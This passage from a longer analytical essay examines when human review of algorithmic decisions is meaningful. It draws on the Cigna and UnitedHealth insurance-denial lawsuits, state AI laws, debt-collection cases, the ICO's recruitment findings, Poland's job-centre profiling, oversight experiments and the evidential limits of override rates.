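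Computer logs may weaken this protection. A log showing that an official never opened a file is evidence of the official's actions, not thoughts, and nobody has to question the official to get it. Private companies have no such protection, because the 1941 ruling rests on the respect courts owe to government agencies. People who sue an insurer can demand its records and question its staff under oath.

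### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

California's Health and Safety Code provides that "no individual" other than a licensed physician or a licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria. Courthouse News, citing ProPublica's figures, reports that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

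Cigna disputes this account. In court papers quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, it called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, Judge Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the suit (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is evidence of what the rule requires, not of what Cigna did.

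Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx. Drozd rejected this argument under both Cigna's insurance policies and the California statute. The policies stated that a "Medical Director" would determine medical necessity, and Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read this to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The same reasoning applied to the statute. On the facts alleged, PxDx, not the doctors, denied the care. Drozd added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

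This reading depends on who made the decision, so it needs no theory of what a reviewer is for. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs object to denials "en masse without meaningful medical review", but the provision they rely on contains neither "meaningful" nor "review". It specifies only who may "deny or modify" a request, which was enough for Drozd.

Drozd treated the provision as requiring a licensed professional to make the decision. A very literal reader could have reached the opposite result, because the statute stops any "individual" without the right licence from denying care, and software is not an individual. On that reading, an insurer could use PxDx to deny any number of claims. Drozd's reading is better, because an insurer should not be able to escape a ban on unqualified staff by using software instead, but it relies on the rule's evident purpose as well as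 its words.

Drozd discussed the rule's effects only when considering ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which overrides many state laws but not those that regulate insurance. The judge held that the California rule regulates insurance because it stops people from giving up a professional's judgement for a lower premium and probably leads insurers to pay more claims.

The ruling also shows how hard it is for patients to prove what happened. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, and that the files of three of the six plaintiffs contained no such letters. Those three had no evidence to the contrary and lost their claims about PxDx. The judge also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for the benefits themselves, because none had identified the policy terms that covered their treatment. The remaining dispute is mostly over how Cigna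 makes its decisions.

That dispute has not reached trial. Morbey and Nicholson, lawyers for the two sides, reported in August that two plaintiffs remained and that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar suit about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

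### Medicare's rule and nH Predict

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets private insurers offer their own version of its coverage, called Medicare Advantage. Before one of these insurers denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. Another Medicare regulation requires the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

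Together, these regulations leave less open to interpretation than the California provision in the Cigna case. If a physician reviewed only a software prediction, the insurer would not have based its decision on the required evidence. The agency that runs Medicare took this view in guidance to insurers in February 2024. It said that an algorithm could help predict how long a patient would need care, but that the prediction alone could not justify ending the care.

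Patients have had little success getting courts to apply these regulations. In November 2023 customers of UnitedHealth sued over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients. The customers allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against denials. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

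In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because they relied on state law, which Medicare's rules displace on the same subject. He allowed two contract claims to continue because UnitedHealth had told customers in its own documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A court would not need to apply Medicare's rules to compare that promise with what the company did.

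A judge in Kentucky took the same approach to a suit against another insurer, Humana, over nH Predict. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) treated the question as whether using AI broke the contract, not whether Medicare law prohibits it. The judge let four claims proceed, including one for fraud. The plaintiffs say they paid for individual assessment by medical professionals and got something worth less. On that theory, customers who never asked for care also lost money, and the contract claims cover them too.

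A federal regulation requires a physician's review, but these patients' cases depend on a sentence in UnitedHealth's paperwork. An insurer that had promised less would be harder to sue. If UnitedHealth dropped the sentence from future policies, the regulation would still apply, but customers might have to rely on the Medicare agency to enforce it.

The contract claims have at least led a court to order UnitedHealth to disclose internal records. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge required the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to "supplant physician decision-making". UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how much care to cover, and what its internal AI Review Board did about the program. The judge refused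 to order disclosure of the source code.

The order covers documents from as early as 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare decisions before and after. The judge noted a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the program. The increase could mean that physicians deferred to the software, but the company may also have changed its policies at the same time. The records on staff incentives should help distinguish these explanations.

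In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, Potter (2026) says the case survived a major challenge. The main question has not yet been tried, and by August the two sides were arguing about money. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they want to recover a "price premium", the amount customers overpaid for insurance that did not match its description. They object that UnitedHealth waited too long to raise a filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved.

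### What newer insurance laws add

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that determination "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A doctor who denied claims in batches without opening the files would violate this requirement, and a court could find the violation without settling what counts as deciding.

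Other states passed their own versions in 2025, with different wording:

| State | Rule on denying care as medically unnecessary | A doctor who reads only the software's recommendation and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | An algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for the denial | Probably a breach, because the doctor relied on nothing else |
| Texas | An automated system may not make the denial "wholly or partly" | Probably a breach, although the insurer could argue that the software only advised |
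| Arizona | A medical director must review each denial and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation | A breach |

The differences matter more if the doctor also skims the patient's notes. In Nebraska, the algorithm would no longer be the sole basis for the denial, so a textualist would probably find that the insurer complied. In Arizona, the insurer would still have to show that the doctor's judgement was independent. The Texas wording is the hardest to apply because "partly" could cover any recommendation that influenced the doctor. That reading would rule out most uses of such software in denials.

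None of these laws protects everyone in the state. ERISA lets states regulate insurance that employers buy, but not plans in which the employer pays claims itself, and those plans cover most American workers with employer health benefits. Under Judge Tunheim's reasoning, these laws would not protect Medicare Advantage customers either.

### Letters that carry a lawyer's name

Debt collectors automated their work decades before health insurers did, and courts developed a test of "meaningful" involvement for the lawyers whose names the collectors used. The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. Christ Clomon owed $9.42 for a magazine subscription. A collection agency sent letters about the debt with a copy of its part-time lawyer Philip Jackson's signature. Jackson had approved the form of the letters, which went to about a million people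 a year, but had not looked at Clomon's file.

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars collectors from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. The court held that Jackson's signature implied that a lawyer had considered Clomon's case and formed a view of it. The duty to review arose from that implication. No law otherwise required a lawyer to review the debt, and the agency could have sent similar letters in its own name.

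A company can avoid this kind of duty by correcting the impression. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same court accepted a letter on a law firm's letterhead because it clearly stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account. If a statute had required a lawyer's review, that statement would have been an admission of breach.

Lawyers can also meet the test without reading every file. In 2018 a federal court in Ohio ruled for Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, a collection firm whose lawyers designed and supervised the process but did not usually look at individual accounts before letters went out. The federal consumer finance regulator argued that the firm's letterhead misled people, but the court found the lawyers' involvement meaningful. The lawyers were more like Baum and Laux's supervisors of a system than participants in each decision.

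The four-second review in *Bock v. Pressler and Pressler* was harder to defend, because the lawyer had signed a complaint filed in court. Professional rules treat that signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the claim. Judge McNulty assessed the review by what the signature implied under those rules rather than by a fixed number of seconds.

The firm appealed, and in 2016 the appeal court sent the case back without deciding whether four seconds was enough. The Supreme Court had just held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a breach of a federal statute does not by itself entitle someone to sue in federal court, so McNulty first had to decide whether the review had injured Bock. McNulty found in 2017 that it had, which allowed the suit to continue. Meanwhile, the consumer finance regulator had brought its own action over the firm's lawsuits, and in 2016 the firm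 and two of its partners agreed to pay $1 million.

*Spokeo* makes it harder to sue in federal court over careless review. A patient whose insurer wrongly refused treatment has an obvious injury, but one whose insurer was right to refuse it may struggle to show what a better review would have changed. One answer is to claim, as the Humana plaintiffs did, that they overpaid for their insurance. Public enforcers do not have to show that they were injured themselves.

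### Words, purposes and impressions

| Ruling | What the reading rested on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* (1936) | The word "hearing", and the purpose of making the decider weigh the evidence | How much the official must read personally |
| *Kisting-Leung* (2025) | The words "deny" and "determine", with some help from purpose | How much thought turns a click into a decision |
| UnitedHealth and Humana (2025) | The insurer's promises to its customers | What happens if the insurer promises less |
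| *Clomon* and *Bock* | The false impression given by a lawyer's name | How much review is enough when there is no disclaimer |

In newer AI rules, the choice of verb may matter more than adding the word "meaningful". Drozd found that Cigna's alleged process broke a rule that reserved the power to "deny" care, even though the rule set no standard of review. Cigna would have found it much easier to satisfy a rule that required only a doctor's "involvement", because a doctor did push the button.

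But a rule that relies on a verb such as "deny" or "determine" is easiest to enforce when the facts are extreme. Suppose a law allowed only a qualified recruiter to reject job applicants. Under Drozd's reading, the score-checker's employer would lose over the 396 applications that nobody opened. The quick reader had 72 seconds for each file, 60 times Cigna's alleged average, and could plausibly claim to have made each decision. To show that this review broke the law, an enforcer would need evidence of the rule's purpose or a list of what the reviewer must consider, like the one in SB 1120.

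Enforcers can rely on the cases about false impressions even where no oversight rule applies. A company that promises applicants "careful review by our team" may be liable for deceiving them if its reviewer only checks scores. Such a claim helps applicants less than a review duty would, because the company can delete the promise without changing its process. Colorado's law avoids this problem for the decisions it covers by also giving people a right to "meaningful human review".

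A legislature should also decide in advance how anyone will prove a breach. A lawsuit against a private company can eventually uncover the records, but the UnitedHealth plaintiffs were still fighting for documents more than two years after they sued. If the defendant is a public official, the 1941 *Morgan* ruling may prevent plaintiffs from asking the most direct questions. A rule for public bodies is therefore hard to enforce unless it requires them to record, at the time, what the official opened and when.

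## How review becomes a formality, and what the evidence shows

A company can turn human review into a formality without anyone intending it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this can happen in her studies of American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up determining what it means.

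### From a vague rule to a sign-off field

Suppose the recruitment company must give every rejection a "meaningful human review". Its lawyer can't tell what the review should achieve, and recommends that a person approve every rejection because that is easy to describe and defend. A compliance officer turns this advice into a procedure. The software supplier adds a "confirm" button and a field for the reviewer's name, and the personnel department writes a policy and prepares an hour of training. Every quarter, a dashboard shows that a human approved 100 per cent of rejections. If a regulator asks about oversight, the company sends the policy, the training register and the dashboard.

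All of these people did their jobs, but after the lawyer, nobody had a reason to ask what the review was for. The dashboard counts approvals because they are easy to count. A rule that lists what the reviewer must consider, as California's SB 1120 does for denials of care, would give the compliance officer something better to check, although reviewers can also tick off the items on a list without considering them.

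The process is complete when a court or regulator accepts the paperwork as proof. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) studied this step using about a thousand federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer compliance from the existence of a policy or procedure without asking whether it worked. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something inside the organisation that a judge could not observe. Both conditions are common in disputes over human review, since a rejected applicant has few resources and a judge cannot observe how carefully a recruiter considered the application.

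The privacy scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argues that privacy officers, impact assessments, training and audits often take the place of real protection, and that companies increasingly buy them from vendors who reduce the law to a checklist. Human review is especially easy to sell this way because the supplier can build the sign-off into the product.

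The theory describes a tendency, which some judges have resisted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept Uber's account of its two-employee check without proof, and Judge McNulty did not simply accept a lawyer's electronic signature but considered the four seconds it took. Edelman's evidence also comes from discrimination law, and there are still too few rulings on AI oversight to repeat the count in that area.

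### The reward for adding a reviewer

Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions give companies a further reason to settle for a nominal reviewer. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to depart from its output, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Adding a nominal reviewer might be enough to avoid the restrictions in the first 20. Green warns that such policies encourage agencies to add a superficial human role instead of changing how they use the software.

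Companies have the same incentive. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says that to avoid the GDPR's protections, they "merely need to institute human review departments". This overstates the ease, because European regulators and some courts look for whether the reviewer has real influence over the decision, but a company may reasonably expect that nobody will check. Wilson and colleagues identify a similar incentive in the EU's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have gained by saying its system had a human in the loop, without explaining what the human did.

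For the recruitment company, the reviewer costs one day's wages for every 400 rejections. Without the reviewer, the company might have to notify 400 people, explain the results and deal with their objections. The reviewer is cheaper only if a glance at each file counts as review. If each file needed ten minutes, the same 400 rejections would take more than eight working days, and the company might prefer to automate openly and offer the safeguards. Few bias audits have been published in New York City, perhaps partly because companies there also want a cheap way to stay outside the law.

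Green also argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make governments more comfortable adopting faulty tools. The survey is good evidence of what policymakers ask for, but the claim about people's abilities depends on other researchers' work, because Green read policies and did not observe reviewers. The survey also predates the detailed definitions in California and Colorado. Even so, the basic approach remains popular. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

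### Recruiters who open only the high scores

More than 30 employers spoke voluntarily to the ICO about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Most thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, before picking candidates for the next stage. The ICO concluded that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

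The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the "green" candidates, may look at some of the "amber" ones, and only glances at the "red" ones. An employer like this could show a regulator an accurate training record even though most rejected candidates never got the review it describes.

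Managers in such a process give their attention mainly to high-scoring candidates, who need it least, and reject low-scoring candidates on the score alone. An employer that judged its review by the files its managers discussed most would overestimate how well the review works, because most of those files would belong to high-scoring candidates.

Some employers don't claim to review rejections at all. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO rejects the argument that human involvement in designing the scoring model is enough, because the designers finish long before anyone applies and cannot change an individual applicant's result.

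These findings show that sham review exists among employers willing to talk to a regulator, but not how common it is. The ICO reports what "most" employers thought and what it "frequently" saw, without giving rates. Employers with more to hide may have stayed away, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO examined how managers made decisions, but not whether they rejected the wrong people. An enforcer who thinks the rule's purpose is to catch errors would still need to find that out.

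### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. The software then proposed a group, which the counsellor could change. People in the third group had no access to most job programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

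Commentators often say that the counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 results. Early ministry data support this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of results, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one. Later accounts put the share of changed results at below 4 per cent, so "under one per cent" may not hold for the system's whole life.

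*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so ignorance or blind trust does not explain their reluctance well. To change a result, a counsellor had to spend time typing a justification that the ministry could inspect, while accepting the result required no justification. The software also displayed a warning that it registered all changes.

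The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. The next year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. In 2025 *How Context Matters* grouped the influences on Polish counsellors under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Most earlier research had focused on the limits of human cognition. Deployers can do less about those limits than about a form that requires counsellors to give reasons only when they disagree with the system.

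The override rate misses much of what the counsellors did, because they could also influence the result through the answers they entered. Homelessness was not on the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work, so one counsellor would choose "too much competition" for a person whose main problem was having no address. Others made sure that a homeless person was placed in the third group whatever the score. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks let the computer decide, while others treated its result as part of a broader assessment or adjusted the group to suit the person's expectations.

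So a low override rate does not prove that humans had little influence. But this influence was hard to check. The unemployed person did not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and could not appeal the result.

The figures also cannot show how many results the counsellors should have changed. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in the middle group and 20 per cent in each of the others, but had not tested whether the formula predicted who would find work. The statute required help that suited each person's needs but did not explain how to assess those needs. A counsellor who disagreed with the software therefore had no clear standard for judging it wrong.

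### Experiments on overseers

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the right answers in advance or building a known bias into the advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took the second approach in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

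The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided without AI, one saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people using it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

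The professionals often ignored the AI, so this was not automation bias as people usually understand it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals still picked up some of the AI's bias, so a high override rate would not have shown that their oversight worked.

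The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. None of the three groups shows what the generic AI would have decided alone. Oversight did not remove the discrimination, but it may have reduced it, because the professionals followed the AI so loosely that their choices were probably less biased than its own would have been.

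The professionals also had little reason to prevent discrimination. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at adding numbers or how much money the applicant had returned, with nothing extra for fairness. They could not interview applicants or see fuller files. In follow-up sessions with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which a policy requiring only "human review" does not provide.

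A smaller trial suggests that training does not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and a chatbot's advice to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Since no group worked without the chatbot, some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

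Experiments like these can show that a biased or mistaken recommendation causes worse decisions, which the ICO's interviews and the Polish statistics cannot. But a short experiment leaves out much of what shaped the Polish counsellors' behaviour, such as caseloads, fear of inspection and months of routine. An enforcer can also learn little from it about how often a particular company's reviewers miss mistakes.

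### When review improves decisions

Reviewers do catch errors in some settings. One of Green's counterexamples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

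The hotline staff knew what the caller had reported and could consult the county's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. The Polish counsellors met the person they were assessing, but had only a few minutes and no clear idea of what a correct result was.

Another way to improve review is to change when people see the machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made participants decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when the software explained its advice. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a supplier that judges its software by user satisfaction may remove these features. The participants were online volunteers judging meals, and professionals with a quota might react differently.

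Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than 100 studies. As Wilson and colleagues summarise the findings, people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two reduced performance on tasks that involved making decisions and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also improved performance when the human alone was better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better.

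That comparison is demanding, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the unaided human it replaced. The average also covers many tasks that have little in common with recruitment or benefits. But the finding fits the evidence from Allegheny, where staff could tell when the software had gone wrong because they had information it lacked. It may also fit Michigan's unemployment agency, whose fraud accusations were wrong less often when a human took part. In both places, the software made serious mistakes that a person handling the case had some chance of noticing.

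As software improves, fewer reviewers will be in that position, which strengthens Huq's case against relying on review to catch errors. The studies matter much less if the purpose is to let applicants contest decisions, because they measured performance, not whether anyone got a hearing.

### Blame and false reassurance

A reviewer who changes nothing can still do harm by taking the blame, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had left crews with little practice at flying by hand in such an emergency.

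Green argues that oversight policies shift blame in the same way, from the agency that chose a tool and the vendor that built it to the official who used it. This could happen in the Polish system, where the counsellor formally made the final decision but the ministry controlled the questions and the scoring, and kept the formula secret until it lost a court case. Likewise, all 400 rejections carry the recruitment reviewer's name, though no one is named as having decided to allow 72 seconds for each.

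The reviewer's presence can also reassure a court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and barred judges from treating it as decisive. This protection depended on judges being able to disagree with the score, and the court had no evidence of how often they would. The court's reliance on this protection resembles the deference Edelman found in discrimination cases, except that the structure that reassured the court in *Loomis* was the judge.

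In Poland, outside scrutiny did more to check the profiling system than the counsellors' power to override it. Campaigners from the Panoptykon Foundation won access to the formula in court, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling, and the state auditor found the exclusion of the third group discriminatory. The government withdrew the system in 2019. Green wants this scrutiny to happen earlier. Before adopting a tool, agencies would have to justify it publicly, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

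Defenders of formal review can reply that even a careless reviewer leaves a record and can answer an investigator's questions. Computer records helped Bock win against the law firm, and reported review times led to lawsuits against Cigna. Software can also keep logs, but a human reviewer can testify about being told by a manager to work faster.

The reply assumes that somebody will examine the record and that the reviewer can speak freely. A reviewer who fears becoming the scapegoat has good reason to insist that every file got proper attention. The way an organisation keeps records can also change what reviewers do. The Polish software collected explanations from counsellors who disagreed with it but not from those who agreed. An auditor could have questioned in detail the 0.58 per cent of results that counsellors changed, but would have had almost no evidence about how they reviewed the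 rest.

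## How an enforcer can read the rule and test the review

An enforcer needs a standard and evidence to judge a review, and an auditor of the Polish job centres would have had little of either. The standard has to come first because it determines which evidence matters.

### Reading the rule

The enforcer should first decide whether the rule is a scope condition or a review duty. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns British organisations not to confuse "human involvement", which determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply, with "human intervention", the review that people can ask for afterwards. LOTI also separates the two. Both sources cover UK data protection law, so extending the distinction to every oversight rule is an inference. An enforcer should want better evidence before accepting that a company has met a scope condition, because applicants lose the law's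 protections once it does.

The next step is to work out what the rule's words require on any view. A requirement that textualists and purposive judges would both accept is a safe minimum. If a person must "review" each application, the score-checker fails, regardless of the review's purpose. The wording can also settle whether spot checks are enough. The UK act requires meaningful involvement "in the taking of the decision", and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, concludes that a company that checks only some decisions has no meaningful involvement in the rest. An enforcer who can settle a case this way should stop there, because nobody then has to decide what the rule is for.

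If the wording doesn't settle the case, the enforcer should list the purposes that the text, structure and history support, with the evidence for each. The Court of Justice works this way, and Colorado's code lets judges do the same when a statute is ambiguous. This evidence is needed because regulators otherwise come up with different purposes. EDPS (2025), the supervisor of the EU institutions' own data processing, defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions". The ICO's *Human review*, written for technical and compliance staff, links review with selection bias and attempts to get round privacy controls. An enforcer who followed the EDPS would compare decisions made with and without the reviewer, while one who followed the ICO page would look for bias and tampering.

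The enforcer should then prefer a reading that serves every purpose on the list. Scalia and Garner and the Court of Justice prefer readings that further a law's purpose, but neither deals with several purposes at once, so this extends their approach. In the recruitment example, the enforcer could require the reviewer to open each application and to have real authority to overrule the software. That would help catch errors, allow for individual justice and make it fairer to hold the reviewer responsible.

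Sometimes no single reading serves every purpose a rule might have. Suppose a company finds that its reviewers make fewer mistakes when they see only standard fields, such as qualifications and dates, and not the applicant's covering letter. Hiding the letter would serve a rule meant to catch errors but defeat one meant to give each applicant individual consideration. The enforcer has to decide which purpose governs, and should publish that decision before penalising anyone for getting it wrong. No court or statute requires this step, which extends to enforcers the proposal by Crootof and colleagues that companies should declare what their reviewers are for.

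Colorado came close to doing this when its Department of Law took comments on its two standards for "materially influence" until 26 October, more than two months before the act applies. But the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the rules on human review provide "clarity as to when review is 'meaningful'". That tells a company what the rules do, but not which purpose should prevail if two conflict. One more sentence saying, for instance, that review exists mainly to let people contest decisions would have answered most of the difficult questions.

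A court rules on things that have already happened, so it cannot publish its reading of the rule in advance, but it can decide a case on narrow grounds. If a review failed under every purpose on the list, the judge can say so and leave the ranking of those purposes to a later case or to the legislature.

### Who has to prove that the review was real

The deployer holds the logs, the training material and the reviewers' targets, which is the main practical reason to make it prove that the review was real.

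The ICO has favoured this approach for years. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Its recent inquiry into recruitment found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further on disclosure. It would have put a deployer in breach solely for being unable to explain how its tool had influenced a decision.

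"Burden of proof" can mean having to produce evidence or losing if the evidence on each side is equally good. Making the deployer produce its records is easy to justify in any dispute. Making it lose when the evidence is equal is easier to justify under a scope condition, where the deployer is claiming an exemption. Under a review duty backed by a fine, the enforcer is accusing the deployer of a breach and should normally have to prove it once it has the records. This division is an inference from how scope conditions and review duties work, and some legislatures may assign the burdens differently.

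A presumption puts a limited burden on the deployer. The enforcer may infer one fact from another until the deployer disproves it, as Colorado now does when an employer has looked at a score. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a match between an output and a decision does not prove that one caused the other. That is true, since good software and a good reviewer will agree most of the time. But a company whose reviewers take notes can explain the agreement fairly easily.

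The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had earlier proposed asking whether the reviewer has "the practical ability and authority to override" the output, not how often the reviewer overrides it. Companies could prove this with documented procedures, override functions and training programmes. The score-checker's employer could supply all of these, and the four changes would confirm that the override worked. The Chamber also expected reviewers to exercise independent judgement, but an enforcer could not tell from the evidence it listed whether the score-checker had used any on the other 396 applications.

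Its proposal is in effect a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place checklists at one end of a range of possible tests for Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor would check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to trust the machine too much, and has a stop button. This is quick, but it may not show that oversight reduces any risk. The list also has no natural end, because someone can always add a more specific item, such as a maximum number of hours on oversight duty.

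At the other end, researchers would watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. They could also compare several designs of the job or the screen. Langer and colleagues think such testing gives real evidence of effectiveness, but it requires people trained in psychology or user research, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a company must repeat the study after each software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing empirically when the result is unclear.

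A presumption could help decide when that is. The recruitment company might pass every item on a checklist, yet have a reviewer who spent 72 seconds on each file and agreed with the software 396 times out of 400. The enforcer could treat that pattern as a reason to require either good evidence of real review or a test. Langer and colleagues do not propose this, but it would answer their worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the company can justify it afterwards.

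### What an override rate can prove

An enforcer cannot judge the reviewer's one per cent override rate without knowing how many of the 400 rejections were wrong, and the log does not show that.

| Share of the software's rejections that were wrong | Number wrong | The most the reviewer can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | Both, in which case the other two changes were mistakes |
| 1% | 4 | All four |
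| 5% | 20 | A fifth |
| 10% | 40 | A tenth |

These are maximums, because some or all of the four changes may have reversed correct rejections. In general,

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

where *e* is the share of rejections that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong rejections that the reviewer reverses, and *m* is the share of correct rejections that the reviewer reverses by mistake. The log supplies the left side of the equation and leaves three unknowns on the right.

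The same override rate is even consistent with no review at all. If someone reads nothing and reverses one file in every hundred at random, *c*, *m* and the override rate are all one per cent, however often the software is wrong. If 20 of each day's 400 rejections were wrong, this person would catch about one wrong rejection every five days.

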